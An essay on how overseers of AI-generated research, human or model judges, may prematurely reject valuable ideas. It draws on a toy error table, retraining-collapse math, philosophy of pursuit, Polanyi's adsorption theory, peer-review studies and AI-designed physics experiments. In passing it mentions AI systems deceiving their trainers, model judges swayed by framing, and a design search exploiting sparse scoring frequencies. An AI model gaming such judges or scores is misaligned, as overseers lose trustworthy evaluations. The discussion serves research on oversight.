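# When overseers reject good ideas from AI: premature dismissal of conceptual advances

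## Two ways to misjudge a new idea

AI systems now produce research ideas in large numbers, including hypotheses in biology, methods for making other AI systems safe, and philosophical arguments. Nobody can follow up all of them, so an overseer, who may be a person or a model, decides which outputs to keep, reward, fund or act on. An overseer can make a false rejection by turning down a sound and valuable idea, or a false acceptance by crediting an unsound one.

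Premature dismissal is a false rejection that happens because the judge lacks the concepts or the evidence to see what an idea is worth. A referee who turns down a good paper after misreading a formula has also made a false rejection, but a second, slower reading would correct it. In a premature dismissal, the judge may understand every sentence and still be unable to tell that the idea matters, however carefully they read, because the theory that would make sense of it, or the instrument that would confirm it, does not exist yet.

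### What an overseer does

A chemist who asks a chatbot for twenty hypotheses and picks one to test in the lab is overseeing an AI, and so is a grant panel that reviews a proposal drafted by a model. Sometimes the overseer is also a model. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, drafts the manuscript and then peer-reviews its own work. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, although that workshop accepts 70 percent of submissions.

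Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that 41 percent of 637 scientists surveyed by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. (The survey team recruited through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented.) Among the scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its outputs, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Scientists with a growing backlog and AI outputs to check will judge at least some ideas on first impressions.

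Letting a model choose does not obviously help. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared three AI judges with human scientists, using the same rubric for both. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and the ratings bunched in the upper middle of the scale. The scientists' ratings are also impressions, so the low correlation does not settle who was right. The bunching is a problem either way, because an overseer with a limited budget has to reject some ideas, and a judge that gives nearly everything a fairly good mark offers little help with that. Model judges are also easily swayed. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that changes to the set-up, such as telling the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel, altered the verdict on more than half of identical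 pairs.

### Work that nothing outside the argument can test

Misjudging a new idea would matter little if every idea came with an independent check, a test that doesn't depend on whether the judge finds the idea convincing. The check could be a simulation, an experiment, or a proof that a computer program verifies line by line. Some checks take much more work than others. Anyone can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but testing a prediction about a protein means making the protein in a lab and trying it in a living system.

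Conceptual work is work that no experiment or formal proof can settle, at least for now. The label describes how people can judge the research, not how much deep thought went into it. General relativity took a great deal of conceptual thought, but it doesn't count as conceptual work in this sense because it predicted how far starlight should bend near the sun, and astronomers could test that by photographing an eclipse. A good part of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) does count. This part is called conceptual alignment research, and it rests on argument and new concepts.

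Nobody can yet run an experiment to check an argument that some training method would stay safe in a system far more capable than any that exists. If somebody builds such a system to find out, a failure could cause the very harm the argument was about. A proposal to replace a muddled notion, such as an AI system's "goals", with a sharper one is hard to test for a different reason. Experimenters can measure a thing only after somebody has defined it, and the proposal is trying to change the definition.

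That leaves a plausibility judgement, based on how convincing an idea seems on reading, before any test of it. Such judgements are somewhat informative, but philosophers have argued over certain questions for centuries without settling them, and some alignment researchers now speak of hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some ideas that can't be tested at first become testable later. Arguments about AI systems that deceive their trainers were purely theoretical until models became capable enough to experiment on, so an overseer who had rejected them for lack of evidence would have done so a few years before they could be tested.

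### A thousand outputs

This example uses made-up numbers to compare the two errors. A model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are real advances. A judge with some skill passes 30% of the advances and 10% of everything else.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advances | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Everything else | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All outputs | 102 | 898 | 1,000 |
| Advances as a share | 2.9% | 0.8% | 1% |

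The judge makes 99 false acceptances and only 7 false rejections, but those 7 are 70% of the real advances. False acceptances are also easier to discover, because people use the 102 outputs that passed and some of the bad ones will fail. Nobody uses the 898 rejected outputs, so the judge doesn't learn about the 7 lost advances and has no reason to doubt the method that rejected them.

A rejection by this judge is also weak evidence that an output is not an advance. An output has a 1% chance of being an advance before the review and a 0.8% chance after failing it, so a second reader of the rejects would start from almost the same odds as the first.

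Making the judge stricter does not help. If the judge halves both pass rates, to 15% and 5%, the passed pile shrinks to 51 outputs and is still 2.9% advances, while the expected number of lost advances rises from 7 to 8.5. The pile would improve only if the ratio between the two rates rose. That is worrying when the judge works by plausibility, since an advance that needs new concepts may look stranger than the ordinary errors around it. If the judge passes 5% of the advances and 10% of the rest, the rejects are slightly richer in advances than the original thousand, and choosing outputs at random would work better than the review.

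### When the verdicts train the model

After a single review, the seven lost advances are still on file, and a better judge could recover them. In training, the verdicts also change the model that produces the ideas. The model produces a batch, the judge scores it, the developers adjust the model to make outputs like the high scorers more likely, and the adjusted model produces the next batch.

In another invented case, half of a model's outputs use familiar approaches and half use unfamiliar ones. The judge passes 30% of the familiar outputs and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, and the developers retrain the model on whatever passes. Out of 100 outputs of each kind, 30 familiar and 10 unfamiliar ones pass, so unfamiliar approaches make up a quarter of the next batch. Each round cuts their odds by a factor of three, from 1:1 to 1:3, then 1:9, then 1:27. After three rounds, one output in 28, or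 about 4%, is unfamiliar. After six, it is one in 730, and a batch of ordinary size contains none. This happens whether or not the unfamiliar ideas were good. If the judge learned to recognize good unfamiliar ideas after the sixth round, there would be none left to pass.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, give the general form of this process. At each step a selector draws a pool of candidates from the model and picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward score. The model then retrains on the picks. With a large pool and perfect retraining, the share p(x) of any output x changes like this:

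p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (the average of e^r over the model's current outputs)

The average is the same for every output, so it cancels when one compares two of them. Each round multiplies their odds by e raised to the difference in their rewards, so a difference of about 1.1 changes the odds by a factor of three. Under a single fixed reward, the model eventually concentrates on the top-scoring outputs, even if their advantage is small.

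An experiment with image generators shows the same drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeatedly retrained a generator on selected samples of its own output, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The generator produced more and more aeroplanes, the class that the selection favoured.

Language models do not always follow this pattern. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly finetuning a model on its own outputs usually leaves a trait unchanged or weakens it, and that changing the random seed generally removed any amplification. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate a set of examples, can leave outputs too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. These results are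 good reason to doubt that repetition alone narrows a model, but they are less reassuring about selection. In the invented case, equal pass rates would keep the odds at 1:1, so all the shrinkage comes from the judge's preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* also cites earlier findings that diversity shrinks when training optimises for preferences. A real training run mixes in other data, so the effect is probably weaker than a factor of three per round, but in the same direction.

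Falahati and colleagues' main result is a partial remedy. If two different rewards take turns, each deciding a fixed fraction of the selections, then under certain conditions the model settles into a stable mixture and keeps producing both kinds of output. Suppose the first judge prefers familiar work by three to one, and a second judge, who makes a fraction q of the selections, prefers unfamiliar work by the same ratio. Solving the two-reward version of the formula gives unfamiliar work a final share of 2q − ½, for q between a quarter and three quarters. If the second judge makes 30% of the selections, unfamiliar work settles at 10% of the output. If it makes a quarter or less, unfamiliar work still dies out, only more slowly.

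The proof also covers only outputs that at least one of the rewards scores highly, and the share of all other outputs still shrinks geometrically. A mixed panel of judges can therefore save an idea that one member likes, but it doesn't help an idea that no member can yet appreciate.

### Believing an idea and working on it

So far the judge has had only two options, pass and reject, but scientists have more. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan separated accepting a theory from pursuing it, which a pass-or-fail verdict does not distinguish. Accepting a theory means treating it "as if it were true", for instance when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer, while pursuing it means spending some effort to see where it leads. Scientists often pursue theories that are, in Laudan's words, "patently less acceptable, less worthy of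 belief, than their rivals". Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, traces the distinction to a puzzle of Paul Feyerabend's. If only well-tested theories deserve a scientist's time, it is hard to see how a new theory could ever get the work it needs to pass the tests.

Many nineteenth-century chemists made this distinction in practice for decades, using John Dalton's atomic theory in their research while refusing to accept it, as Whitt recounts in *Theory Pursuit* (1990). Nyrup, in a 2017 doctoral thesis, adds the case of Jöns Jacob Berzelius, who did extensive work on atomic weights and set out every difficulty he could find in the theory, in order to learn whether to accept it.

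Laudan held that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition with the highest current rate of progress, even if an older one has solved more problems in total. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised this rule in light of the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing, and Fischer finds it hardly helpful for choosing among novel theories. The rule can't be applied to an idea that a model has just produced, because the idea has no record of progress to measure.

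Simple decision theory gives an overseer more usable guidance (the thresholds that follow are not Laudan's). Let p be the probability that an idea is true, V the value of a true idea, L the loss from relying on a false one, and c the resources needed for a trial to determine whether the idea is true.

Suppose an idea has probability p of being true. Accepting it gains V if it is true and loses L if it is false, so acceptance is worthwhile when pV > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(V + L). Pursuing it means running a trial that uses resources worth c. The trial gains V if the idea is true and loses only those resources if it is false, so pursuit is worthwhile when pV > c, or p > c/V.

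Suppose a real advance is worth V = 100, accepting a false one does L = 300 in harm, and trying an idea takes c = 2, all in the same units. L is high to represent an error such as a false assurance that a system is safe. Accepting an idea then requires a probability above 300/400, or 75%, that it is a real advance. Pursuing it requires a probability above 2/100, or 2%. About 2.9% of the 102 outputs that the judge passed were real advances, so they were worth trying but far from reliable enough to accept. Trying all of them would take 204 units and yield three advances worth 300 in total.

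Turning down a true idea can therefore be reasonable. An overseer who gives an idea a 3% chance, on the best evidence there is, and declines to rely on it has acted correctly, even if the idea turns out to be true thirty years later. The term "false rejection" describes the outcome and doesn't imply blame. The avoidable mistake is to drop an idea altogether because it falls short of 75%, as though it had fallen short of 2%. Nyrup's more detailed model of pursuit adds the option of suspending judgement, so an investigator may accept a hypothesis, reject it or do neither, whether it is true or false.

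When testing an idea takes almost no money or effort, the idea needs very little plausibility to be worth testing. Nyrup gives the example of the search in the late 1980s for a "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity, with a range of around a hundred metres. By the end of 1990 physicists regarded the hypothesis as conclusively refuted. Some still continued the experiments, because the apparatus was already set up and might detect some other departure from Newton's law.

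Pursuing too many ideas is just as real a mistake. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, borrow their framework from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while each one takes time, energy and money to verify. They also dispute the view that pursuing an idea is just accepting it with a lower bar. Simplicity, or the power to unify separate facts, may be a good reason to work on a theory even if it is a poor reason to believe it. People seem to follow something like this in practice. In the three studies of *Explanatory considerations guide pursuit* (2019), how good an explanation seemed predicted which hypotheses people would pursue, though less strongly than it predicted what they believed. This has a drawback for unfamiliar ideas, because an idea in terms the reader has not yet learned will tend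 to look like a bad explanation, and the reader will then be less likely to believe it or pursue it.

Philip Kitcher raised an older objection to pursuing unlikely ideas at all. He argued that working on a doctrine that is probably false is likely to lead to more falsehood, so a lone truth-seeker should stick to the best-supported theory. In his view, only a community that wants to hedge its bets has reason to assign someone to unlikely theories. Nyrup replies that testing a false hypothesis by reliable methods produces a truth, namely that the hypothesis is false. This seems right, but it depends heavily on the methods being reliable.

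The 2% threshold assumed a trial that shows for certain whether an idea is true, and that assumption fails in conceptual work. Suppose the only available trial is more reading and argument by a judge who endorses 30% of true ideas and 10% of false ones, and the overseer then relies on whatever the judge endorses. On average, a true idea now gains 30 and a false one loses 30, before subtracting 2 for the trial. Pursuit is worthwhile only when p is above 32/60, or about 53%, even though V, L and c are unchanged. The threshold for pursuit was low because the trial ended in an independent check, and without that check most of the difference between pursuit and acceptance disappears. An overseer can still do as Berzelius did, and keep working on an idea while declining to rely on it. That keeps L out of the calculation, but c keeps accumulating, with no set date for an answer.

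## Polanyi's adsorption theory and what journals reject

Between 1914 and 1916, as a young man in Hungary, the chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of adsorption, the process by which a solid surface holds on to gas, as the charcoal in a gas mask does. His field rejected the theory for decades, but it turned out to be largely right. In *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, a 1963 article in *Science*, he argued that the rejection had been unavoidable and that science could not do without the authority behind it.

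He assumed that the surface attracts gas molecules over some distance, and that the pull on a molecule depends only on its position, whatever other molecules are around it. Each point near the surface then has a fixed adsorption potential, written ε, which is the work the attraction does in bringing a molecule there from far away. The potential is highest next to the surface, so gas condenses there first, and the condensed layer thickens as the pressure rises. At the outer edge of the layer

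ε = RT ln(p_s / p)

where p is the pressure of the gas, p_s is the pressure at which it would condense with no surface to help, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant.

In this theory the attraction doesn't change with temperature, so measurements at one temperature predict the results at another. Suppose a piece of charcoal takes up a certain volume of condensed gas at 200 kelvin when p is 10% of p_s. At 250 kelvin it should take up the same volume when T ln(p_s/p) has the same value, which happens when p is about 16% of p_s. A laboratory can check this prediction, and Polanyi had strong experimental evidence.

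Polanyi's theory went against what physicists had just learned about matter. They had discovered how much of its structure depends on electrical forces, so they expected electrical forces to hold a gas to a surface as well. The electrical force on a molecule depends on its neighbours, but Polanyi's theory assumed that the neighbours made no difference. The American chemist Irving Langmuir also had a rival theory, which Polanyi had not heard of when he worked out his own. It explained adsorption by a layer one molecule thick, held by short-range forces much like chemical bonds. Polanyi later moved to Germany and defended his theory before leading experts, including Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber, but did not convince them. The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent wrote in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972) that the authorities of the time found the theory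 ridiculous, and that Polanyi believed defending it any longer would have ended his career if he had not had more acceptable work to publish.

The obstacle disappeared around 1930, when the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why electrically neutral molecules attract each other. In his theory, the attraction comes from a resonance between the molecules and other molecules hardly shield it, which made Polanyi's assumption reasonable. Even so, Stent reports that chemists did not rediscover the adsorption theory until the 1950s. Langmuir's picture, which the critics defended, still works for gases that bond chemically to a surface.

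Polanyi wrote that this "miscarriage of the scientific method could not have been avoided". He argued that scientists can work together only if most of them share a view of how nature works. To keep that view, they have to presume that evidence against it is wrong and set it aside even when they can't explain it. Sometimes the evidence is sound, and rejecting it delays science by years. Polanyi called the dangers of scientific authority "an unceasing menace to scientific progress" but still thought the authority indispensable.

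### Polanyi's defence and the judge of AI output

Part of this defence applies more strongly to AI output than it did to physics in 1916. Scientists who checked every claim that contradicted accepted knowledge would have no time for anything else. According to UC Press's summary of *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later collection of responses to Stent's article, Stent also thought it appropriate to ignore such claims. A model can write its hundredth heretical theory as easily as its first. Polanyi's colleagues could at least see that he believed his theory, because he was risking his career on it, but an overseer gets no such signal from a model.

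The presumption is also justified only when the accepted view has a strong record. The electrical theory of matter had one because it explained a great deal, and an overseer who judges AI-written chemistry can rely on established chemistry in the same way. Conceptual alignment research has no theory with a comparable record, so a strong presumption there would mostly protect whatever the overseer already believed.

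Polanyi was defending the authority of a whole community whose members judge separately. In *The Republic of Science* he compared scientists to helpers putting together a puzzle, each watching for a chance to add a piece. He argued that putting them under a single authority would reduce their joint effectiveness to that of the person in charge. A research system has such an authority if one model scores all its output, and running a thousand copies of that model doesn't add an independent judgment.

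The defence also assumes that a rejected idea survives somewhere. Polanyi did other work after the rejection and was still around when London's theory appeared. A model's rejected output has no author who will remember it and raise it again fifteen years later. If the model is trained on the verdicts, later versions also become less likely to produce anything like it. So although Polanyi could reasonably describe a wrong rejection as a delay, wrongly rejecting an AI's idea may lose it permanently.

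Even for physics, the argument better explains why nobody accepted the theory than why so few people pursued it. Physicists had good reason not to rely on it, but measuring adsorption at a few more temperatures would have taken modest effort and been informative whichever theory was right.

### Stent's premature discoveries

Stent used Polanyi's case to support a more general account of premature discovery. He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical knowledge, meaning what scientists generally accept. His main example was Oswald Avery's discovery, published in 1944, that genes are made of DNA. An extract of bacteria that cause pneumonia restored the protective coat to some members of a harmless mutant strain that had lost it. Avery purified the active substance and showed that it was DNA.

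Geneticists knew about this result and discussed it, but did little with it for eight years. In 1950, some of the most eminent geneticists wrote essays for their field's fiftieth anniversary. Only one of the 20 essayists gave Avery's discovery more than a passing mention, and he doubted that the DNA was pure. Stent, a young researcher in 1948, had also missed its importance, and later wondered how his career would have gone if he had recognized it.

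The obstacle was most chemists' belief that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order along its whole length, because a molecule that repetitive can't carry hereditary information. Erwin Chargaff then showed that the proportions of the four units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of the viral DNA enters the cell and at least 80% of the protein stays outside. Within months, geneticists accepted that DNA carries hereditary information. The experiment left as much as a fifth of the protein unaccounted for, so it probably persuaded them partly because they could by then see how DNA might do this.

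This kind of neglect has other explanations. According to the summary in *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), the sociologist Bernard Barber's well-known 1961 study found that scientists resisted discoveries that clashed with the science in vogue, and that professional specialisation and the discoverer's standing also played a part. Chargaff attributed some of the neglect of DNA research to the researchers' modesty. A judge who doesn't know where an AI output came from can't be swayed by the author's modesty or standing, but can still resist ideas that clash with current science. Stent's examples are also open to dispute. Mir and Ausloos cite a 1975 paper that blamed purely technical reasons for the slow reception of Avery's work, and a 1970 note by Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, that rejected the story of Mendel's neglect.

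The main objection to Stent is that people can recognize prematurity only afterwards. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) accordingly defines premature discoveries as ones that scientists fail to attend to in time and later describe as ahead of their time. Stent thought people could recognize prematurity as it happened, and he gave two examples from his own day. Some psychologists claimed to have transferred a memory from a trained animal to an untrained one by injecting or feeding it an extract of the first animal's tissue, and other researchers claimed evidence for extrasensory perception. Stent called both claims premature whether or not they were true, because nobody could connect them to what was known about brains or physics. He saw no point in neurophysiologists spending time checking the memory experiments.

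His test works in advance, but it doesn't identify which ideas are discoveries. It put both claims in the same class as Avery's DNA work, and neither has become accepted knowledge since. An overseer who applies it to an AI output can learn that the idea has no connection to what people currently know, but that is true of a few breakthroughs and a great deal of nonsense. Asking what blocks the connection is probably more useful. In Avery's case, the obstacle was one mistaken belief about the structure of DNA, which chemists could test and did, while extrasensory perception conflicted with elementary physical laws.

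### What three medical journals turned down

Famous vindications such as Polanyi's and Avery's are a selected sample, because few people write histories of rejected theories that turned out to be wrong. Measuring how often reviewers reject good work requires following ordinary submissions, including the rejected ones.

In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) tracked 1,008 manuscripts that researchers had sent to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*, three leading medical journals, in 2003 and 2004. The journals published 62 of them, and another 757 later appeared elsewhere. The other 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition. On average, editors and reviewers judged well. Papers that editors rejected without review got fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and papers with worse reviews got fewer than those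 with better ones. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers.

The journals could have missed all of the top 14 papers by chance. If they had drawn their 62 papers at random from the 819 that eventually reached print, they would have drawn one of the top 14 on average, and none about a third of the time. The result therefore suggests that the journals had little skill in finding the best work, not that they avoided it. If they had been three times as likely to accept one of the 14 as to accept an average paper, they would have missed all 14 less than 3% of the time. The comparison is slightly worse for the journals than these figures suggest, because appearing in *The Lancet* probably brings a paper extra citations.

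Editors rejected 12 of the 14 (86%) without sending them to reviewers, and Siler and colleagues wonder whether peer review is ill-suited to the most important ideas. However, one or more of the journals also rejected 772 of the 1,008 manuscripts (77%) without review, which is not a much lower rate. Editors do rely heavily on impressions at this stage. According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026), one editor usually decides quickly, often from the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest, and editors of the same journal who screen the same manuscripts agree only modestly.

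Some of the 14 rejections may not have been mistakes. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), executive editor of *The BMJ*, replied that its editors don't try to predict citations. They look for work that could change clinical practice or interest a broad readership, so they may reject an excellent paper that does neither. Whether overseers are wrong to reject an AI's output likewise depends on what they were selecting for.

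Other research shows the same pattern, in which peer review filters out weak work fairly well but is poor at identifying the best. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018), rejected manuscripts received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review and concluded that it filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work. Boudreau attributes this partly to reviewers having to judge new knowledge with existing knowledge, using cues that are least informative near the frontier.

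### Novelty after publication and at submission

It is hard to tell from citations whether the rejected papers were novel. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured the novelty of 661,643 research articles published in 2001 by looking at the journals each one cited. A pair of journals counted as new if no earlier reference list had included both, and it counted for more if the journals had little in common. About 89% of the articles had no new pairs. Wang and colleagues classed articles that scored in the top 1% of their field as highly novel, and tracked citations for 15 years.

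They illustrate the measure with a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope. The microscope photographs the surface of a block of brain tissue, the machine shaves off a thin slice, and the microscope photographs the next layer. Nine of the 171 journal pairs in the paper's references were new, which put it among the most novel 1% in its field. The paper has since become important for mapping connections between neurons, but it didn't reach the top 1% of cited biology papers until 2012.

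Among the articles published in 2001, highly novel ones had 57% higher odds of becoming one of the top 1% most-cited papers in their field than comparable articles with no new pairs. That raises the chance from about 1% to only about 1.6%, and highly novel papers were also more likely than ordinary ones to end up among the least cited. They were less likely to be top-cited over the first couple of years, and pulled ahead from the fourth. Within their own field they trailed for seven years and never gained a significant advantage, but their odds of being top-cited by other fields were 95% higher. The journals that published them had impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) about 17% lower than the journals that published comparable papers.

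This delay lasts years, whereas Polanyi and Mendel waited decades. Waits that long seem to be rare. Mir and Ausloos describe an analysis by Wolfgang Glänzel and Garfield of about half a million papers from 1980, which found that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. But such counts can't include ideas that were never published, and Wang and colleagues counted a new pair of journals only if another paper used it within three years. That rule excludes meaningless combinations, but also good ones that everybody ignored.

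Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals, and found no penalty for novelty. They scored a manuscript as novel if its most unusual pairs of cited journals were very unusual, and as conventional if its typical pairs were common, so one manuscript can be both. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. Conventionality helped much more, with a gap of 19.9 points, although it hurt at *Cell*. Reviewers had no strong preference for or against novelty, but editors favoured it. Among *Cell* manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, the most novel fifth still had an advantage of 18.1 points.

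Teplitskiy and colleagues usually needed a manuscript's published version to score it, so they left out rejected manuscripts that never appeared anywhere or that they couldn't trace, which make up about half of *Cell*'s rejections. Such omissions could reverse a result. For example, a hypothetical journal accepts 10 of 100 novel manuscripts and 15 of 100 ordinary ones, and 40 of the rejected novel manuscripts and 70 of the rejected ordinary ones later appear elsewhere. Among the traceable manuscripts, the journal seems to have accepted 20% of the novel ones (10 of 50) and about 18% of the ordinary ones (15 of 85), though the true rates are 10% and 15%. Teplitskiy and colleagues also checked a subset of *Cell* manuscripts in their original form, and novelty at submission still predicted acceptance. This eases the worry that revision changes a paper's novelty, but it is weaker evidence about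 the manuscripts they left out.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies define novelty differently. Wang and colleagues' highly novel papers are a tiny group with several combinations nobody had made before, while Teplitskiy and colleagues' top fifth includes many papers that are only somewhat unusual. Editors could easily like mild novelty and resist extreme novelty. Neither score measures whether a paper's concepts are new. A theory of adsorption with an ordinary chemistry reference list would score low on both, however strange its assumptions were.

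They also observe different decisions. Wang and colleagues observe where papers were published, which depends on where authors submitted them as well as on what journals decided. Perhaps researchers with unusual papers submit to lower-impact journals. The difference in impact factor appears only after adjusting for field, team size and similar factors. Without the adjustment, novel papers appear in journals with slightly higher impact factors.

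Teplitskiy and colleagues give a reason to doubt that reviewers are generally biased against novel papers. Such papers earn more citations, and the scientists who cite papers are much the same people who review them, so it would be inconsistent for them to be biased only when reviewing. Wang and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because the extra citations came from other fields, while reviewers usually come from the paper's own field.

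The most important difference for AI output is probably when the work is judged. Studies of grant review mostly find the novelty penalty that Teplitskiy and colleagues didn't. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment at a medical research university in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom that can explain both findings without assuming that reviewers are prejudiced. An idea can only change people's minds if they doubt it beforehand. A scientist applying for a grant has no results to answer that doubt, whereas a scientist submitting a finished paper does.

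On this account, the better results from journals don't apply to an overseer reading a model's list of hypotheses, because hypotheses are proposals. An experiment can turn a hypothesis into a finding, but conceptual work stays at the proposal stage, where unfamiliar ideas do worst.

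## AI designs and proofs that could be checked before they were understood

If people can test a proposal quickly, it doesn't have to look convincing first. AI systems have produced physics designs, a move in Go and a mathematical proof that experts took for mistakes or would normally have ignored. In each case, people had some way to test the work before they could explain it.

### A detector that looked like "just a mess"

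LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, has two L-shaped detectors with four-kilometre arms. Laser light bounces back and forth along the arms, and a passing wave changes the length of one relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. The physicist Rana Adhikari led the team that optimised the detectors in the mid-2000s. After the first detection in 2015, he wanted a design that would pick up a broader range of frequencies, so he turned to software that the physicist Mario Krenn had first written for tabletop experiments in quantum optics.

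Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that nobody could make sense of the AI's first designs. Adhikari said they had no symmetry and called the result "just a mess." The team found a way to tidy them up, but he would still have told a student who brought him one, "No, no, that's ridiculous."

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) describe the method in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. They estimate that ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly transparent mirrors that divide a beam) allow more than 100 million layouts, far too many to try one by one. So they built a single adjustable layout, a grid of cells in which four mirrors surround each beam splitter. The software can change every distance, every laser's power and every mirror's transparency. A fully transparent mirror is equivalent to no mirror, so changing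 these values gradually can turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable values, and one setting of them reproduces Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO design.

Their search program, Urania, starts with a pool of thousands of random or recycled designs. It runs 1,000 searches in parallel, each adjusting a design's parameters in the direction that improves the detector, and better designs replace the ones they came from. Another routine removes parts that make no difference. A standard simulator called Finesse computes each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies, and designs that put too much laser power through a component score lower. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the search had found 50 or so designs that beat Voyager. The researchers had already tuned Voyager's settings for each target, so the improvement had to come from the layout.

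One of these designs had an extra ring, three kilometres long, in which light circulated between the main instrument and the light detector. The team needed months to work out what it was for. Random fluctuations in the brightness of the light in the arms push the mirrors. A moving mirror shifts the phase of the light (the timing of its waves), as a gravitational wave does. But because the fluctuation that changes the brightness also pushes the mirrors, a detector that measures the right mixture of brightness and phase can cancel much of this noise. The right mixture is different at each frequency. The ring delays different frequencies by different amounts, so that one measurement can work for all of them.

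Krenn and Adhikari's paper compares the design with a known scheme, variational readout. According to Quanta Magazine, the design was probably using principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had had these ideas. It would then have covered about a third to a half more space, because volume grows with the cube of the detector's range. The paper reports much larger gains, up to 4.2 times the sensitivity of the tuned Voyager for the broadband designs, but that figure is for the best frequency and leaves out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors.

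Adhikari said he would have thrown the design out without the simulator, and few people knew the instrument better. The simulator, Finesse, applied the same laws of optics to messy and elegant layouts.

Some of the odd designs were useless, though. When Krenn and colleagues computed sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania found designs with very narrow peaks exactly at the tested frequencies, so they scored very well in simulation. Later the team noticed that some simplified designs had unacceptable thermal noise, which the score had left out, and searched again with at least five metres between components instead of ten centimetres. It took people who knew the physics to catch both problems. The broadband design would still need better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies, and all the paper's evidence comes from simulation, so more testing is needed before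 anyone should spend money on a ring.

### Entangling photons that never met

Two photons are entangled when they share a single quantum state, so that measurements on them agree more closely than any classical explanation allows. Entanglement swapping, which Anton Zeilinger and others proposed in 1993 and an experiment confirmed in 1998, entangles photons that have never interacted. Physicists had long assumed that entangled particles had to start out together. The method starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement on B and C destroys them and leaves A and D entangled.

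Krenn's group wrote a program called PyTheus that designs such experiments as graphs. Each dot in a graph stands for a path that ends in a photon detector, and each line between two dots stands for a source that sends one photon down each of the two paths. PyTheus computes the quantum state that the whole graph would produce, measures how far it is from the state the researchers want, and adjusts the weight of each line until the difference is zero. For entanglement swapping, the researchers ruled out any direct interaction between the two photons they wanted to entangle.

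The resulting design has four sources and four paths. The two receivers, whom physicists call Alice and Bob, are at the ends of paths 1 and 4 respectively. Paths 2 and 3 carry helper photons.

| Source | Paths its two photons take | Polarisation of the photon that reaches Alice or Bob |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 and 3 | vertical |
| P2 | 4 and 2 | vertical |
| P3 | 1 and 2 | horizontal |
| P4 | 4 and 3 | horizontal |

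The experimenters keep only the runs in which exactly one photon arrives on every path. If two sources fire, this can happen only when they are P1 and P2 or P3 and P4. Any other pairing sends two photons down one path and leaves another empty. For example, P1 and P4 both use path 3 and miss path 2. When P1 and P2 fire, Alice and Bob both get vertical photons, and when P3 and P4 fire, they both get horizontal ones. The photons overlap so exactly that nothing in the apparatus records which combination occurred, so the two possibilities add into one state, HH + VV, which is a maximally entangled pair. The experiment produces this pair without a source that joins path 1 to path 4, an entangled pair beforehand, or a joint measurement.

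Søren Arlt, Krenn's student, found this design while looking for the best way to do entanglement swapping. It looked nothing like the 1993 design. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine.

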